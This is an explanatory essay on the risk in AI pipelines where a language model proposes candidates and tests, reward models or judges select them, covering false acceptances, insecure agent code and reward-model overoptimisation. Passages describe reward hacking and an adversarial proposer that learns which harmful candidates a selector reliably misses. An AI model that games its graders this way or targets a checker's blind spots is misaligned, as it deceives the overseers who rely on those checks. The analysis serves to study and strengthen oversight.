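# Where risk enters in generate-then-select AI pipelines

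## What proposers and selectors do, and how their errors combine

Many AI systems produce their output in two steps. One component, the proposer, generates candidates, such as answers to a question, programs, proofs, training examples or whole models. Another, the selector, accepts, rejects or ranks them, and only the selected candidates go further. The proposer is usually a language model. The selector may be a set of software tests, a model trained to give scores, a classifier, a proof checker or a person. Engineers build systems this way because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Harm can enter the pipeline through the proposer's candidates, through the selector's mistakes or what it selects for, or through the effect each component has on the other.

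When a user describes a change to a program, Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, can write several versions at once for the user to choose from. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's announcement of this feature, called "Best-of-N". A faulty program can go into use if every version has the same security hole, or if the user picks the tidiest version without reading it closely. Software can also do the picking. Some benchmark scores in Anthropic's Claude 4 release came from sampling several outputs and "selecting the single best via an internal scoring model", according to the fine print quoted in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter.

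### Accepting, ranking and searching

*The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) separates two jobs that a selector can do. In verification, it judges each candidate on its own against a criterion of correctness and accepts or rejects it. In ranking, it compares several candidates and keeps the best. Many papers call a ranking model a verifier, but the distinction matters for safety. If every candidate is bad, a verifier can reject them all, whereas a pure ranker still returns the one that scores highest.

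Rejection sampling is verification in a loop. The pipeline draws candidates one at a time until the selector accepts one, usually with a cap on the number of draws. Best-of-n is the standard form of ranking. The proposer draws n candidates y₁, …, yₙ for a prompt x, and the pipeline returns the one with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). The score often comes from a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure as a random search for a high-scoring output. With a larger n, the candidates are more likely to include a strong response, but also more likely to include one that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

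*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that, as the number of draws grows, accepting or rejecting candidates leads to the average quality of everything the selector would accept, while taking the top-scoring candidate leads to the quality of the candidates at the very top of the score range. Which is better depends on the selector. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, taking the top score from a combination of many weak checkers gave 86–93% correct answers, against about 81% when language models acted as accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same top-score method reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

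A selector can also guide generation while it is under way, so its judgements affect which candidates are produced as well as which are selected. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes search methods that alternate between generating and evaluating. An outcome verifier scores final answers, while a process verifier scores intermediate steps so that the search can drop a weak line of reasoning early and extend a promising one. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) treats guiding the search through a vast space of candidates as the verifier's main role.

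### Two kinds of error, and the option of returning nothing

A false acceptance occurs when the selector accepts a wrong or harmful candidate. A false rejection occurs when it rejects a correct and harmless one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a common source of each: software tests can miss unusual inputs, and checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model acting as a verifier tends to work out its own solution and compare the candidate with it. When the model's solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved such a mistake.

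In rejection sampling, a false rejection leads to another draw, while a false acceptance ends the search. In *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide computing effort among problems, a false acceptance can remove an input from the pool with a wrong answer attached. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as the lesser problem because the proposer can try again. This reasoning holds only if another attempt is allowed. Iyengar studied a software agent that made one attempt at each task and passed its work through a model-based checker. The checker lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

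If the selector accepts nothing, the pipeline can abstain. Studies treat this case differently. Iyengar counts it as a failure. Stroebl and colleagues score it as zero, while rewarding correct programs and penalizing wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues fall back on the unfiltered answers, which is harmless in a benchmark but would give users of a deployed system the answers the selector had rejected.

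*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses questions with known answers to find how many samples a model must draw before the set contains an acceptable answer often enough, and abstains if no permitted number suffices. A filter then removes doubtful answers, with a limit on how often it may discard correct ones. Both guarantees protect against losing the right answer, but neither directly caps how many wrong answers get through, the number that matters most for harm.

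### The odds rule

How safe is a candidate that the selector has accepted? Suppose that each candidate is either harmful or harmless. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(harmless | accepted) = P(harmless) × P(accept | harmless) / P(accept)

and the same holds with "harmful" in place of "harmless". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(accept) and leaves the odds rule:

**odds that an accepted candidate is harmless = odds before selection × P(accept | harmless) / P(accept | harmful)**

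The proposer determines the odds before selection, and the selector determines the ratio, which alone controls how much selection helps. A selector that accepts at random has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however many candidates it rejects.

If 1% of a proposer's candidates are harmful, the odds that a candidate is harmless are 99 to 1. A selector that accepts 95% of harmless candidates and 10% of harmful ones multiplies those odds by 9.5, to about 940 to 1, so roughly 0.11% of accepted candidates are harmful. If half of the candidates are harmful instead, the same selector raises the odds from even to 9.5 to 1, and 9.5% of accepted candidates are harmful. That is some ninety times the share in the first case.

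Even the smaller rate adds up over many acceptances. If each accepted candidate has a 0.11% chance of being harmful, a thousand independent acceptances will include at least one harmful candidate about 65% of the time.

The next table compares improving the proposer, so that it produces a tenth as many harmful candidates, with improving the selector, so that it makes a tenth as many false acceptances. The selector accepts 95% of harmless candidates throughout.

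| Pipeline | Harmful before selection | Harmful candidates accepted | Harmful among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm, starting point | 1% | 10% | 0.106% |
| Rare harm, safer proposer | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0105% |
| Rare harm, stricter selector | 1% | 1% | 0.0106% |
| Common harm, starting point | 50% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Common harm, safer proposer | 5% | 10% | 0.55% |
| Common harm, stricter selector | 50% | 1% | 1.04% |

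When harm is rare, cutting the proposer's harmful share tenfold helps about as much as cutting the selector's ratio P(accept | harmful) / P(accept | harmless) tenfold, because the harmful share after selection is close to the product of the two. When harm is common, the safer proposer helps more. Cutting the harmful share from 50% to 5% lowers the odds of harm nineteenfold, while the better selector lowers them only tenfold.

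The rule describes accepted candidates, so a pipeline that often abstains looks safer when measured per request. With half of the candidates harmful, a single draw yields a harmful output 5% of the time and no output 47.5% of the time. If a second draw is allowed after a rejection, the chance of a harmful output rises to 7.4%, and with unlimited draws it approaches 9.5%. Iyengar derives the corresponding formula for correct answers, which multiplies the chance that the selector accepts anything by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More draws increase only the chance of acceptance.

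Agreement among selectors is informative only to the extent that they don't share the same errors. If a candidate must pass two selectors that err independently, their ratios of correct to wrong acceptance rates multiply, so two checks with a ratio of 9.5 each would give about 90. But independence is hard to achieve. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, the same vote helped, cutting acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

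### What the symmetry assumes

The equal value of a safer proposer and a stricter selector rests on four assumptions:

- The selector's error rates stay fixed when the proposer changes.
- The proposer does not react to the selector.
- The selector measures the property that matters.
- Harm is visible in a single candidate.

The nine cases below test these assumptions. Most of the experiments on error rates concern wrong answers, not dangerous ones. The same algebra applies with "correct" in place of "harmless", though a selector may well catch one kind of fault more easily than the other.

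The assumption of fixed error rates is the easiest of the four to check, and it does not hold up well. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model's errors were often obvious, such as contradictions, while the strong model built a coherent argument on an early mistake. If a new proposer made a tenth as many errors, but the verifier's false acceptance rate rose by the same proportion as in this example, the number of wrong answers accepted would fall about fourfold rather than tenfold.

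Iyengar found the same pattern with software tests on short programming tasks. The tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact rates.

Stroebl and colleagues report that the weaker the model, the more often a program that passes the standard tests is wrong. The odds rule reconciles this with Iyengar's apparently opposite finding. Iyengar's figures are for P(accept | wrong), whereas the result from Stroebl and colleagues concerns P(wrong | accepted), which also depends on the proposer's accuracy. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, their wrong programs pass at Iyengar's two rates, and the tests accept every correct program, then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong,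 against about 3% of the strong model's. Each wrong program from the strong model is far more likely to pass the tests, but the strong model produces so few of them that its accepted programs are still less likely to be wrong.

Resetting the selector's threshold can correct some of the drift in error rates. In Iyengar's data, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models when the threshold stayed the same. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each proposer so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to reset. In either case, error rates measured with one proposer are poor evidence about the next, so anyone who changes the proposer has to measure the selector again.

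A selector can measure accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic correctness checks, such as those available for mathematics and code, capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out safety and tone. If the property being tested is unrelated to harm, the ratio in the odds rule is 1 and selection gives no protection. If the selector favors harmful outputs, the ratio is below 1. For example, a selector that rewards persuasiveness might accept 30% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones, which would raise the harmful share from 1% to about 1.5%. A selector that applied the same criterion more accurately would raise it further.

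The rule also assumes that each candidate is harmful or harmless on its own. But two changes to a program may each be harmless and together open a security hole, and ten thousand training examples may shift a model's behaviour even if each one looks unobjectionable. When harm comes from a combination of items, P(accept | harmful) isn't meaningful for a single item, and the selector would have to judge the whole collection.

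### Three kinds of proposer

Proposers differ in how they respond to selection. An indifferent proposer draws its candidates from the same distribution whatever the selector does. The usual example is a language model sampled repeatedly with the same prompt. It may have learned from other graders during training, but it does not adjust to the current selector. The odds rule therefore applies directly, with error rates measured on a sample of the proposer's own candidates. An indifferent proposer's errors can still be hard to catch. The coherent but mistaken solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study came from ordinary sampling, with no feedback from the verifier.

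An adaptive proposer's later candidates depend on the selector's earlier verdicts, as in search or training against a selector's score. *LLM-as-an-Improver* reuses the verifier's detailed judgements to write further candidates before choosing again. Liu and colleagues explain that developers fit and test a reward model on one distribution of responses, but optimisation then moves the proposer towards responses that were rare or absent there. Accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one. Optimisation also favours whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Raising the proxy score without serving the goal behind it is called reward hacking, and a proposer can do it without intending to.

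An adversarial proposer is one that the analyst assumes is trying to get harmful candidates accepted. The assumption may be false of a given model, but it lets the analyst assess how much safety would remain if it were true. Average error rates are then a poor guide to risk, because the proposer chooses which harmful candidates to submit. Suppose the errors of the earlier selector, which accepts 10% of harmful candidates, are random and independent. An adversary then has to keep trying, and has a better than even chance of getting a harmful candidate accepted by the seventh attempt. If the selector instead always accepts one particular tenth of harmful candidates and always rejects the rest, an adversary that knows which tenth can draw all its harmful candidates from it. P(accept | harmful) is then 100%, and if 1% of candidates are harmful before selection, slightly more than 1% are harmful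 afterwards. In a test on randomly chosen harmful candidates, both selectors would accept about 10%.

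## Sampling programs until the tests pass

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In the simplest pipeline that uses unit tests, a language model writes a program, a computer runs the tests, and the model tries again from the same prompt if any test fails. The user gets the first program that passes them all. This is rejection sampling with an indifferent proposer. A cheap model that solves a task once in fifty attempts will almost certainly solve it within three hundred, so resampling seems to let weak models match strong ones.

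A wrong program may pass the tests before a correct one does. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. They used each collection's original tests to select programs and much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check them. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance.

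Some of the false acceptances were programs with ordinary mistakes that no input in the original tests could expose. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

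### The ceiling on resampling

Take a single task. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, t the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. Each attempt ends the search with a correct program with probability pt, and with a wrong program with probability (1 − p)f. If the search continues until something passes, the chance that the result is correct is

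**P(correct | passes) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)**

This is the odds rule applied to one task. The rule does not depend on the number of attempts, so more compute cannot raise the limit it sets on resampling. Only a selector with f = 0 avoids that limit, as a proof checker does for the exact statement it checks.

A weak model therefore cannot catch up with a strong one if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is above the weak model's ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues found many cases where unlimited attempts by a weaker model would still do worse than one attempt by GPT-4o. Across several model families, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker, largely because of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

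Running more tests makes the chosen program more likely to be correct, though with diminishing returns. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, had a small model write 128 programs per problem, filtered them with some or all of the available tests, and chose the most common program among those left. On MBPP, the chosen program was correct 66% of the time with no tests, 76% with one test, 86% with ten, and 90% with the whole suite, which also defined correctness. On CodeContests, a set of much harder competition problems, it was correct 2.6% of the time with no tests, 15.7% with one, 17.1% with ten, and 20.7% with the whole suite.

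### Why false acceptances rise with the number of attempts

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted grows as the pipeline makes more attempts. This happens because the mix of unsolved tasks changes, even though each draw is independent and the tests stay the same. Easy tasks leave the pool early, usually with a correct program, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass.

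Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, 80% of attempts are correct, 2% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. On a hard task, 1% are correct, 3% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. The last column of the table gives the average value per task if a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −4, and returning nothing is worth 0.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks that get a program | Wrong among accepted programs | Average value per task |
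|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 5.8% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 52% | 7.9% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 59% | 13.7% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 67% | 20.7% | −0.02 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 38.7% | −0.94 |

With one attempt, 94% of accepted programs are correct, because nearly all of them come from easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task gets an accepted program, so each hard task counts as much as each easy one. About 2.4% of the accepted programs for easy tasks are wrong, against 75% for hard tasks, which averages to about 39%. The ceiling, which is the average of the formula above over all tasks, is therefore 61%, but someone who measured the tests only on single attempts could easily mistake 94% for the ceiling.

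After a run of failures, the next program that passes is therefore more likely to be wrong. In this example, a task has a 16% chance of being easy after one failed attempt and a 3% chance after two. If a wrong program does 4 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts. If the ratio is above about 16, it is better not to try at all.

Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real samples, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a false acceptance. They shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times and averaged the results. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though the calculation treated computing as free. They point out that the penalty could be well above 1 where security matters, since a bug may become an exploitable vulnerability.

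False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also fitted a model with two levels of task difficulty to Llama 3.1 8B. In this fit, 58% of tasks were easy, Llama was right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of all wrong programs. The share of accepted programs that are wrong then rises from 16% after one attempt to 28% with unlimited attempts. The rise is smaller than in the example above because the real tasks were less sharply divided between easy and hard.

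Iyengar bounds the loss in correct answers when tests accept some wrong programs. Compared with tests that accept just as many correct programs but no wrong ones, the loss is at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average false acceptance rate. If that rate is 1%, the loss over five attempts is at most five percentage points, and it can become large only over many attempts.

### Wrong patches in real projects

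Each HumanEval task is to write a single function. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task is to write a patch for an issue reported in an open-source project, and the patch must pass the project's own tests. Developers wrote many of those tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, so passing them may be weak evidence that a different patch for the same issue is correct.

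*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stricter tests for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The team added tests for code that the originals never ran, then had a language model write plausible but faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and added more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stricter tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

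In one task, a small gap in the test let faulty patches through. The fix had to pass a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of value to text. The researchers read 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained a logic error and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

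Stricter tests can also reject correct work. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the reference patch, and they revised those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the patches.

The number of false acceptances researchers find depends heavily on how thoroughly they check. An earlier set of added tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches (less than 1%). *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two other studies of SWE-bench, which found that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems and 12.75% of patches from an early agent were wrong. All of these figures are probably too low, since each check would miss some errors.

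Tests designed to catch wrong answers do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 patches that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks, and submitted them to LeetCode's official judge, which rejected four (1.85%). Contest organisers choose inputs to defeat wrong submissions, whereas a maintainer who has just fixed a bug mostly wants to know that the fix works.

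Stronger models still have this problem. Yu and colleagues used patches from the agents that led the leaderboard at the end of 2025, and one in five was still wrong. The gap between passing the tests and being correct may widen on longer tasks. In *SpecBench* (2026), the tests available to the agent cover features one at a time, while hidden tests combine them, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a hidden test might need all three. Agents almost always passed the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with the complexity of the task. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, although an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap.

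### When a model writes the tests

Outside benchmarks, a new feature or bug report rarely comes with tests, so coding agents often write their own. Stroebl and colleagues studied only human-written tests, but warned that model-written tests might also reject correct programs.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from the current or previous generation. Agents wrote tests for 619 software issues, and the researchers ran them on 82,579 patches that they had already sorted into correct and wrong using the official tests. The last column below is the ratio from the odds rule, which is a rough minimum because runs without a clear verdict count as neither acceptance nor rejection.

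| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 3.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 2.1 |

These selectors are weak. If half the patches are correct, a ratio of 4.7 still leaves about 17% of the accepted ones wrong. Lu and colleagues removed the issues that were easiest to write tests for, so the rates would probably be better on everyday work.

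When a pipeline resamples until the tests pass, a long search is likely to find any kind of wrong patch that the tests accept. Whether such a patch exists therefore matters more than the average rejection rate. The tests from GPT-5.6-sol rejected every wrong patch on only 48% of the issues. They rejected every wrong patch, accepted every correct one and reproduced the original bug on 9%. No other model did better on this combined measure.

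The false rejections require extra attempts. They also lower t and therefore the ceiling, because each time the tests reject a correct program, a wrong one has another chance to pass first. If the tests in the earlier example rejected half of all correct programs, the wrong share with unlimited attempts would rise from 39% to 45%.

One issue that Lu and colleagues examined concerned a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix, as a good test should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests did, so it accepted some patches that they rejected. It also required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests did not, so it rejected some patches that they accepted. The issue mentioned neither requirement, so it is not obvious that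 the official tests were better at identifying correct patches.

Model-written tests are also weaker when the program and its tests share a misunderstanding. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks and left the tasks and their hidden tests unchanged. Models then wrote 64 programs per task, along with the tests used to choose among them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the chosen program was correct 72% of the time, down from 86% without the sentence. The selector chose a wrong program when a correct one was available on 12% of tasks, up from 5%.

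The misled models wrote fewer tests that could have exposed the mistake. The share of tests with inputs that contradicted the false sentence fell by 9.6, 12.9 and 18.9 percentage points for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, while a true but irrelevant sentence had little effect. Removing the false sentence from only the test-writing prompt, while keeping the same programs, led to fewer wrong choices. Generating more tests from the misleading prompt helped only a little. These models are small and old by late 2026, but an ambiguous request could mislead a stronger model in the same way. Running more tests would not reveal that the model had misread the request.

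Carefully built graders have faults too. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) audited the hidden graders of their own benchmark for rebuilding software and found 28 defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work. In all but one of the 28 cases, the researchers had at first blamed the model. In one false acceptance, a program meant to simulate fluids instead evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported its own error as zero, and the grader accepted that figure without checking it. The count may understate false acceptances, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

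### Code that works but is insecure

All of these errors concern whether a program does what the user asked, but a program can do that perfectly and still let an attacker in. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that measures function and security separately. It contains 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects. A human developer had originally written each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The agent receives only a description of the feature. Human-written functional tests then check whether the feature works, and security tests check whether the agent's code has the original flaw.

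The agent framework SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the requests, but the code was also secure for only 11.8% of them, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. In one case, the agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The feature worked, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to learn which usernames existed.

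More functional tests of the same kind would not have helped. SusVibes tasks have about 67 functional tests on average, and the benchmark includes a task only if the original, vulnerable code passed them. If secure and insecure programs pass the functional tests equally often, the ratio in the odds rule is 1. Resampling would then produce working code for more requests without changing the insecure share.

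Warning the agent about security flaws helped a little. When Zhao and colleagues told it which type of flaw to avoid, secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1% of requests, while working solutions fell slightly, to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely flaws itself, 14.5% of requests produced secure solutions and 50.0% produced working ones.

Newer models do better on both counts. Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes. The table combines results from its leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with later results from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026).

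| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The two Cursor entries have the same functional score, but one produced more than twice as many secure solutions as the other. A selector that used only the functional tests could not distinguish between them.

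Fable 5.1's working solutions are insecure 57% of the time, against 87% for Sonnet 4's. But Fable 5.1 produces almost twice as many working solutions, so the share of all requests that end in working, insecure code rose from 39% to 50%. A user who accepts whatever passes the functional tests would receive insecure code more often from the newer model, at least on tasks like these. The benchmark includes these tasks because a developer once got them wrong, so ordinary code should offer fewer chances for such mistakes.

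Part of the improvement could also come from memory, because the flaws and their fixes are public. Compagna's figures exclude solutions that the model appeared to recall from training or look up. Without that correction, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for secure solutions, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%.

Someone still has to find the secure patches among the working ones. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure fixes for about $10 each, but that its patches required roughly $7,800 of human review because a reviewer has to read all of them to learn which are secure. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Even so, cheaper generation doesn't reduce the cost of reading each patch, and a model that passes more functional tests gives reviewers more patches to read.

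## Taking the highest-scoring of many answers

Developers often use a reward model to select among answers that no test suite can check, such as summaries, advice or replies to complaints. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers. Best-of-n then returns the answer with the highest score.

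Training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues set out. It ties each choice to the difference between two scores:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))**

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Adding 100 points to every score would not change these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. They can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. Developers who want the pipeline to abstain when no answer is acceptable have to set a threshold using other data.

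### Why the winner's score is too high

A score is the answer's true quality plus an error, so the top-scoring answer is likely to have both high quality and an error in its favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that answers with score s then have an average quality of

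**s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))**

If an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then an answer's true quality is on average half its score. The highest-scoring of 10 answers scores about 2.2 on average and has a true quality of about 1.1. The highest-scoring of 100 scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of about 1.8. A selector that made no errors would pick answers with a true quality of about 1.5 and 2.5 from the same pools.

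Judging this pipeline by the scores of the answers it selects makes the improvement look twice as large as it is. A second score whose errors are independent of the first score's would be right on average, because the selection did not favour answers that the second score overrates.

As the number of candidates n grows, the gap between the selected answer's score and its true quality widens, but its true quality keeps rising. Under these assumptions, scoring errors make extra candidates less valuable but never harmful.

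### What makes true quality fall

Gao and colleagues found that true quality did fall after a point, so at least one of the assumptions fails in practice. The errors may have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. If they do, the winner among enough candidates will have an enormous error, whatever its quality. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's true quality rises at first, then falls back towards that of a single random answer. It cannot fall lower while errors are independent of quality, because the better of two answers with the same error always scores higher.

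A selector does worse than chance only if it overrates bad answers in particular. This can happen when its errors are concentrated on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data. For example, Gao and colleagues write that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They expect that failures of this kind caused most of the decline in their experiments.

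Adding one unusual kind of answer to the example above shows the effect. It makes up one in a thousand of the proposer's answers and has a true quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 10, far above any ordinary answer.

| Candidates | True quality without the unusual answers | Chance that an unusual answer wins | True quality with the unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
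| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | almost 100% | −2.0 |

A developer who checked the reward model on 300 random answers would have a 74% chance of seeing none of the unusual kind. The reward model would then look sound, yet a pipeline that drew 1,000 candidates would return an unusual answer most of the time.

### How far selection can move the output

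Two measures describe how far best-of-n can move the output away from what the proposer would have written unaided. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, take the probability that the pipeline returns it, divide by the probability that the proposer writes it in a single attempt, and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the pipeline's outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for any reward model

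**divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n**

The limit is about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. The formula is nearly exact when the n candidates are unlikely to include the same answer twice. But Beirami and colleagues point out that if the proposer has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, however large n is.

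The other measure concerns a particular output. If the proposer writes it with probability p in one attempt, then

**P(best-of-n returns it) ≤ n × p**

The pipeline can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it. If a single draw produces it with probability p, the chance of that is at most np. The same bound follows from an exact formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for the case where no two answers have the same score. Let a be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the output, and b the probability that it scores strictly lower, so a − b = p. Best-of-n returns the output with probability aⁿ − bⁿ, which equals (a − b) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1, and is therefore at most np.

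If the proposer gives a dangerous answer one time in a million and the pipeline selects from 1,000 answers, the pipeline gives a dangerous answer at most one time in a thousand. This holds even if the reward model scores dangerous answers above all others. The same bound applies to the combined probability of a whole class of outputs. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring share of a proposer's outputs, have a similar bound. The risk may still be too high, since over a million requests the expected number of dangerous answers could rise from one to almost a thousand.

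For rare harms, the n·p bound is much more informative than the divergence. Another pipeline with the same divergence of 5.9 could return the one-in-a-million answer 48% of the time. The divergence is an average of logarithms, so even an enormous increase in one output's probability adds little to it. Developers often limit divergence when they train a model against a reward model, but that limit alone gives far less protection than drawing a fixed number of candidates from an unchanged proposer.

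### The rise and fall in experiments

Human judgements of quality are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they selected answers with a small model and measured true quality with the large one.

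True quality rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, it closely followed

**true quality = d(α − βd)**

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The peak is at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

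The size of the proposer mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter proposer gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the scores of their selected answers were inflated by almost the same amount. This suggests that the decline depended more on the selector than on the proposer, though two sizes are limited evidence.

One prompt was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the pipeline answered that it was a sponge. With 100, it returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a much lower "true" score. With 30,000, it described a pothole. The large reward model used to measure "true" quality scored this above the sponge, so it had errors of its own. The set-up also leaves out scores that accurately measure the wrong goal.

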